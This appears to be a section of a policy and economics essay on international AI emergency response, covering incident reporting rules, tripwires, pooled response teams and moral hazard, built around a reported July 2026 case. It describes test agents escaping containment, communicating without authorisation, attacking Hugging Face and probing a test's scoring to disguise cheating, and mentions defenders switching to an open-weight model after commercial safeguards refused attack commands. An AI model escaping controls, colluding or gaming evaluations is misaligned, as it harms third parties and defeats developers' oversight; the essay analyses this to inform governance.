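| Notification | No. Any number of people can act on the same warning. | Yes if the sender keeps it confidential, no once it is public. | Club good or public good |
| Containment | Responders' time is rival, but the protection isn't. | No, if the danger would otherwise spread. | Public good |
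| Assistance | Yes. A team in one country can't help another at the same time. | Yes. The team can refuse to come. | Private good, or club good while a shared pool has spare teams |
| Investigation | Investigators' time is rival, but their findings aren't. | Yes, until someone publishes the findings. | Private service with club or public findings |

Containment comes closest to a pure public good. If a government shuts down a model that is attacking hospitals around the world, it protects hospitals in countries that did nothing to help. But drastic containment can do widespread harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers measures as extreme as shutting down networks and power supplies, which would hurt many people the AI system had not yet reached.

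### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its most capable models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

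| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission. |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff began dealing with an outage that agents had caused. The people in charge didn't grasp how far the agents had got, and testing later resumed. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an attack by AI agents. It had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. |
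| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected those agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public. |

The victim therefore detected the attack before the developer did. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), which cites sources who spoke to Reuters, the FBI had also heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it. The delay mattered because agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

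Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. On the same day as OpenAI's report, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, released a 91-page analysis. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and that the investigators took no payment.

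The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that its models were looking for solutions to the test. The correction is useful to other developers because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' motive.

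OpenAI's report contains another finding that competitors can use. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Developers now have reason to give agents an acceptable way to abandon a task that may be impossible.

The investigators had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI as saying that what OpenAI knew, and when, is still an open question. Forlini points out that OpenAI also withheld the prompt it had given the agents. The published findings are a public good, but OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could ask.

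METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A standing rule would help most if it also set the scope of investigations in advance, because a developer that suspects its own staff missed something is likely to want a narrow investigation.

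### What registration, disclosure and tripwires could have changed

In Venice, IDAIS proposed that states prepare for emergencies by adopting model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories didn't define these measures, but each has a fairly clear use.

Registration means telling a national authority that a model exists and who is responsible for it. IDAIS (2023) recommended this at its first meeting for models above a certain level of capability. With a register, Hugging Face could have described the attack to the authority on 16 July, and the authority could have asked every developer with a sufficiently capable model to check its logs. OpenAI might then have found its agents a few days earlier. The register would have needed to include models that developers use only internally, because an unreleased model did most of the damage.

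Disclosure gives the authority information it can use before or during an emergency, such as what a model can do, which of its safeguards are switched off and how to stop it. If OpenAI had disclosed in May that an agent had got onto the internet, other developers could have looked for the same behaviour in their own tests.

A tripwire is a warning sign agreed in advance, together with the action that must follow. For example, a developer might have to stop all testing of a model that gets unauthorised internet access until someone outside the test team has reviewed the case. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped about six weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. The Venice statement's early-warning thresholds are similar, but they depend on a model's capabilities rather than its behaviour.

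Tripwires will sometimes stop harmless work. The developer bears the whole loss from each false alarm but gets only part of the benefit when an alarm is real, so it will tend to set its tripwires to trigger too rarely. This is a reason for an outside authority to set, or at least approve, them.

The EU has adopted some of these ideas. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends "trigger points" for further evaluation. Developers also have to estimate when they might build a model above the highest risk tier, which gives authorities time to plan.

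### Why people report late

The nuclear industry has had rules on reporting accidents since the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to tell the agency and any country that may be affected as soon as an accident threatens to spread dangerous radiation across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident.

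The International Health Regulations (IHR) work similarly for disease. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single case of a disease on the "always notify" list, such as smallpox or SARS, is enough to require notification. For other diseases, officials answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could lead to trade restrictions, and must report the event if at least two answers are yes.

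Governments still have reasons to delay reporting. In November 2021, South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Under the IHR, governments must avoid unnecessary restrictions and justify any extra ones, but the WHO can't punish those that don't comply.

Suppose that reporting an outbreak at once would stop it but cost a country $2 billion in lost trade and tourism. If the government waits, there is a 70% chance that the outbreak dies out unnoticed and a 30% chance that it spreads and costs the country $4 billion. Waiting costs $1.2 billion on average, so the government waits. A wider outbreak would also cost other countries $50 billion, so the decision to wait costs them $15 billion on average. They could pay the country $1 billion to report promptly and still be much better off.

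An AI developer that reports an accident may likewise lose customers or face lawsuits, so governments can't rely on voluntary reports. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that these laws may not have covered the July attack. Three of the laws' four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers to escape controls, but only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

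At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. As with the FRONTIER Act, a stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

Gomez and colleagues think some AI incidents belong on an "always notify" list. A developer may see its model help someone make a biological weapon but have no way of knowing whether an attack followed. They propose immediate escalation for this kind of help, for theft of a model's weights, and for a developer's loss of control over its model. The July attack would probably have qualified for immediate escalation.

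The rules were tested on ten cases, including cyber-espionage by a state and a large number of sexual deepfakes. They worked well for sudden, serious events. They also triggered a response to the deepfakes, but only because the framework groups incidents with a common cause. Each image was too minor to trigger a response by itself, although one chatbot produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no international response under the rules, so the design still needs work.

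Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a short notice first and a full report after the emergency. They also want states to share reports with federal agencies and close allies. California currently accepts reports in confidence and exempts them from its public-records law, which may make developers more candid, but other potential victims can't act on a warning that stays in one office. Anyone can read OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, but the database relies on media reports and so can't include undisclosed accidents.

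### Sharing response teams

Few countries could afford to keep a full team of AI emergency specialists waiting for something to happen. Suppose that each of ten states has a 5% chance each year of needing one, and that the risks are independent. If the states share two teams, and each team can handle one emergency a year, the chance that the teams are enough is the chance that zero, one or two states need them:

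0.95¹⁰ + (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹) + (45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) = 98.8%

Demand therefore exceeds supply in only about 1.2% of years. If a team costs $20 million a year, each state pays $4 million for its share instead of $20 million for a team of its own. The pool is a club good because the teams can refuse to help states that don't pay, and one member's right to call for help barely reduces the other members' access to it.

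The calculation doesn't hold if all ten states use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this each year and no other risk. Each state is as likely to need help as before, but all ten now need it at the same time, once every 20 years on average, and eight go without a team. The teams therefore miss 80% of emergencies, compared with about 2.5% when the risks are independent.

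Even if the shared model accounts for just one percentage point of each state's 5% risk, the two teams can't respond to about 17% of emergencies. To cover everyone in a shared failure, the ten states would need ten teams, so pooling would save them nothing.

One advantage of a shared failure is that a single fix may work for everyone. If the developer can shut the model down or correct the fault, all ten states benefit, and one state's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A good emergency plan would therefore rely on the developer to fix the model and reserve the teams for damage that only people on the spot can repair, such as a failed hospital system. This won't work if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies.

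Hugging Face discovered during the July attack that access to AI tools can be another bottleneck. Its staff tried to analyse the attackers' activity with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Developers could approve emergency teams for such programmes in advance, and many teams could then use the same model at once, given enough computing power.

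Countries adopted a second nuclear convention, on emergency assistance, in 1986. A state that needs help can ask for it directly or through the IAEA. Other states must quickly decide whether they can provide it, but they don't have to agree. When deciding whether to charge for their help, they consider factors such as where the accident began and the needs of developing countries. If they don't provide it for free, the state that asked reimburses them.

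A rule that can make a country pay for the emergency help it requests could be unfair when an accident crosses a border. If a plant in one country contaminated another, the victim might have to pay for the response. An AI convention with the same rule could make a country pay for help after a foreign developer's model attacked its hospitals. It would be fairer to pay the helpers from a common fund and recover the money from the developer later.

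### Plans and capacity in 2026

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries, including the United States, China and India. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only about 40% had them for responding to incidents. About a quarter had them for incident reporting, and under 30% for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. Arrangements that exist on paper can fail in practice, so countries may be less prepared than these figures suggest.

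Researchers have produced many plans for AI emergencies since 2025. Gruetzemacher lists proposals from RAND, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and offers another for catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. For accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock markets. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should instead escalate in stages and remove the threat before they lift the emergency measures. The plan also calls for governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if people can survive it.

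Other proposals rely on existing institutions. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that a UN office could develop procedures for cross-border incidents. Both could act without waiting for a new treaty. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* argues that governments already have most of the legal tools and need to agree on how to use them. One such tool is an agreement that lets emergency satellite equipment cross borders without the usual legal delays.

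The world has monitoring, some reporting laws and many plans, but apparently no standing international team for AI emergencies. The response to the July incident depended mainly on the two companies and the advisers they hired. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that the president's science adviser was briefed. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, later wrote to OpenAI about making testing safer and more transparent. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had little success obtaining key records.

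### Whether rescue weakens prevention

A developer that refuses to join an audit regime might still expect help after an accident, because the accident would endanger everyone. That expectation would give it less reason to prevent accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and it also arises when banks expect governments to bail them out.

The developer is right to expect some help. If containing an accident costs other countries $20 million and spares them $800 million of damage, they will contain it however irresponsible the developer has been. They could threaten beforehand to withhold help, but nobody would believe them.

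But containing the danger is different from rescuing the developer. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million a year to cut its yearly risk of an accident from 5% to 1%. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what an accident would cost and how much the developer would save on average by cutting the risk.

| Help after an accident | Developer loses | Others lose | Yearly value of prevention to the developer |
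|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,000 | 4% × 400 = 16 |
| Containment only | 350 | 200 | 4% × 350 = 14 |
| Containment and help with the developer's own recovery | 150 | 200 | 4% × 150 = 6 |

If the developer expects full help, prevention is worth only $6 million a year to it, so it won't spend the $10 million, but it will if it expects only containment. An audit regime can therefore contain every accident but reserve help with recovery, such as specialists to rebuild systems, for its members. Expecting full help, members would be tempted to cut back on prevention, but auditors could check that they didn't.

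Even full help for careless developers would be better than no help for anyone. In an invented example where each rescue costs $20 million, full help without prevention costs everyone together an average of $18.5 million a year. With no help, the developer would pay for prevention, but the total would be $24 million because the remaining accidents would do much more damage. Containment alone, with prevention, would cost $15.7 million. For a small accident that is cheap to prevent, refusing help could cost less than providing it.

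The regime could also give full help and charge the developer for it. Charging only the $20 million cost of the rescue wouldn't be enough, because the developer's loss from an accident would rise to $170 million, which would make prevention worth $6.8 million a year. The charge has to exceed $100 million before prevention pays. If the developer also had to compensate other people for their $200 million of losses, the total charge of $220 million would be enough.

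But a large charge gives the developer a reason to hide the accident. Full help saves it $250 million, so if it could escape the charge by keeping quiet, it would stay quiet whenever the charge exceeded $250 million. Mandatory reporting, with a $200 million fine for concealment and a 50% chance of discovery, would raise that threshold to $350 million. Liability and mandatory reporting therefore work better together than either does alone, at least for accidents that the developer survives and can afford to pay for.

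California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the July attack, Mission Local reports. If investigations like this lead to penalties, developers will have more reason to make their tests secure. They may also become less willing to follow OpenAI in disclosing accidents voluntarily, which strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure.

Helping a victim such as Hugging Face creates much less moral hazard, because the victim didn't build or test the model that attacked it. Free help might make some companies a little more careless about security, but it wouldn't make the model's developer less careful unless it also reduced what the developer had to pay.

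A developer outside the regime may also get worse help than it expects. Responders might not know what its model could do, whom to call or how to shut the model down, and they would need permission to enter its data centre. A government that refused foreign inspectors might refuse foreign responders too. Other countries could then only defend their own systems. Registration and an agreed plan could have saved time for both the developer and the rest of the world.
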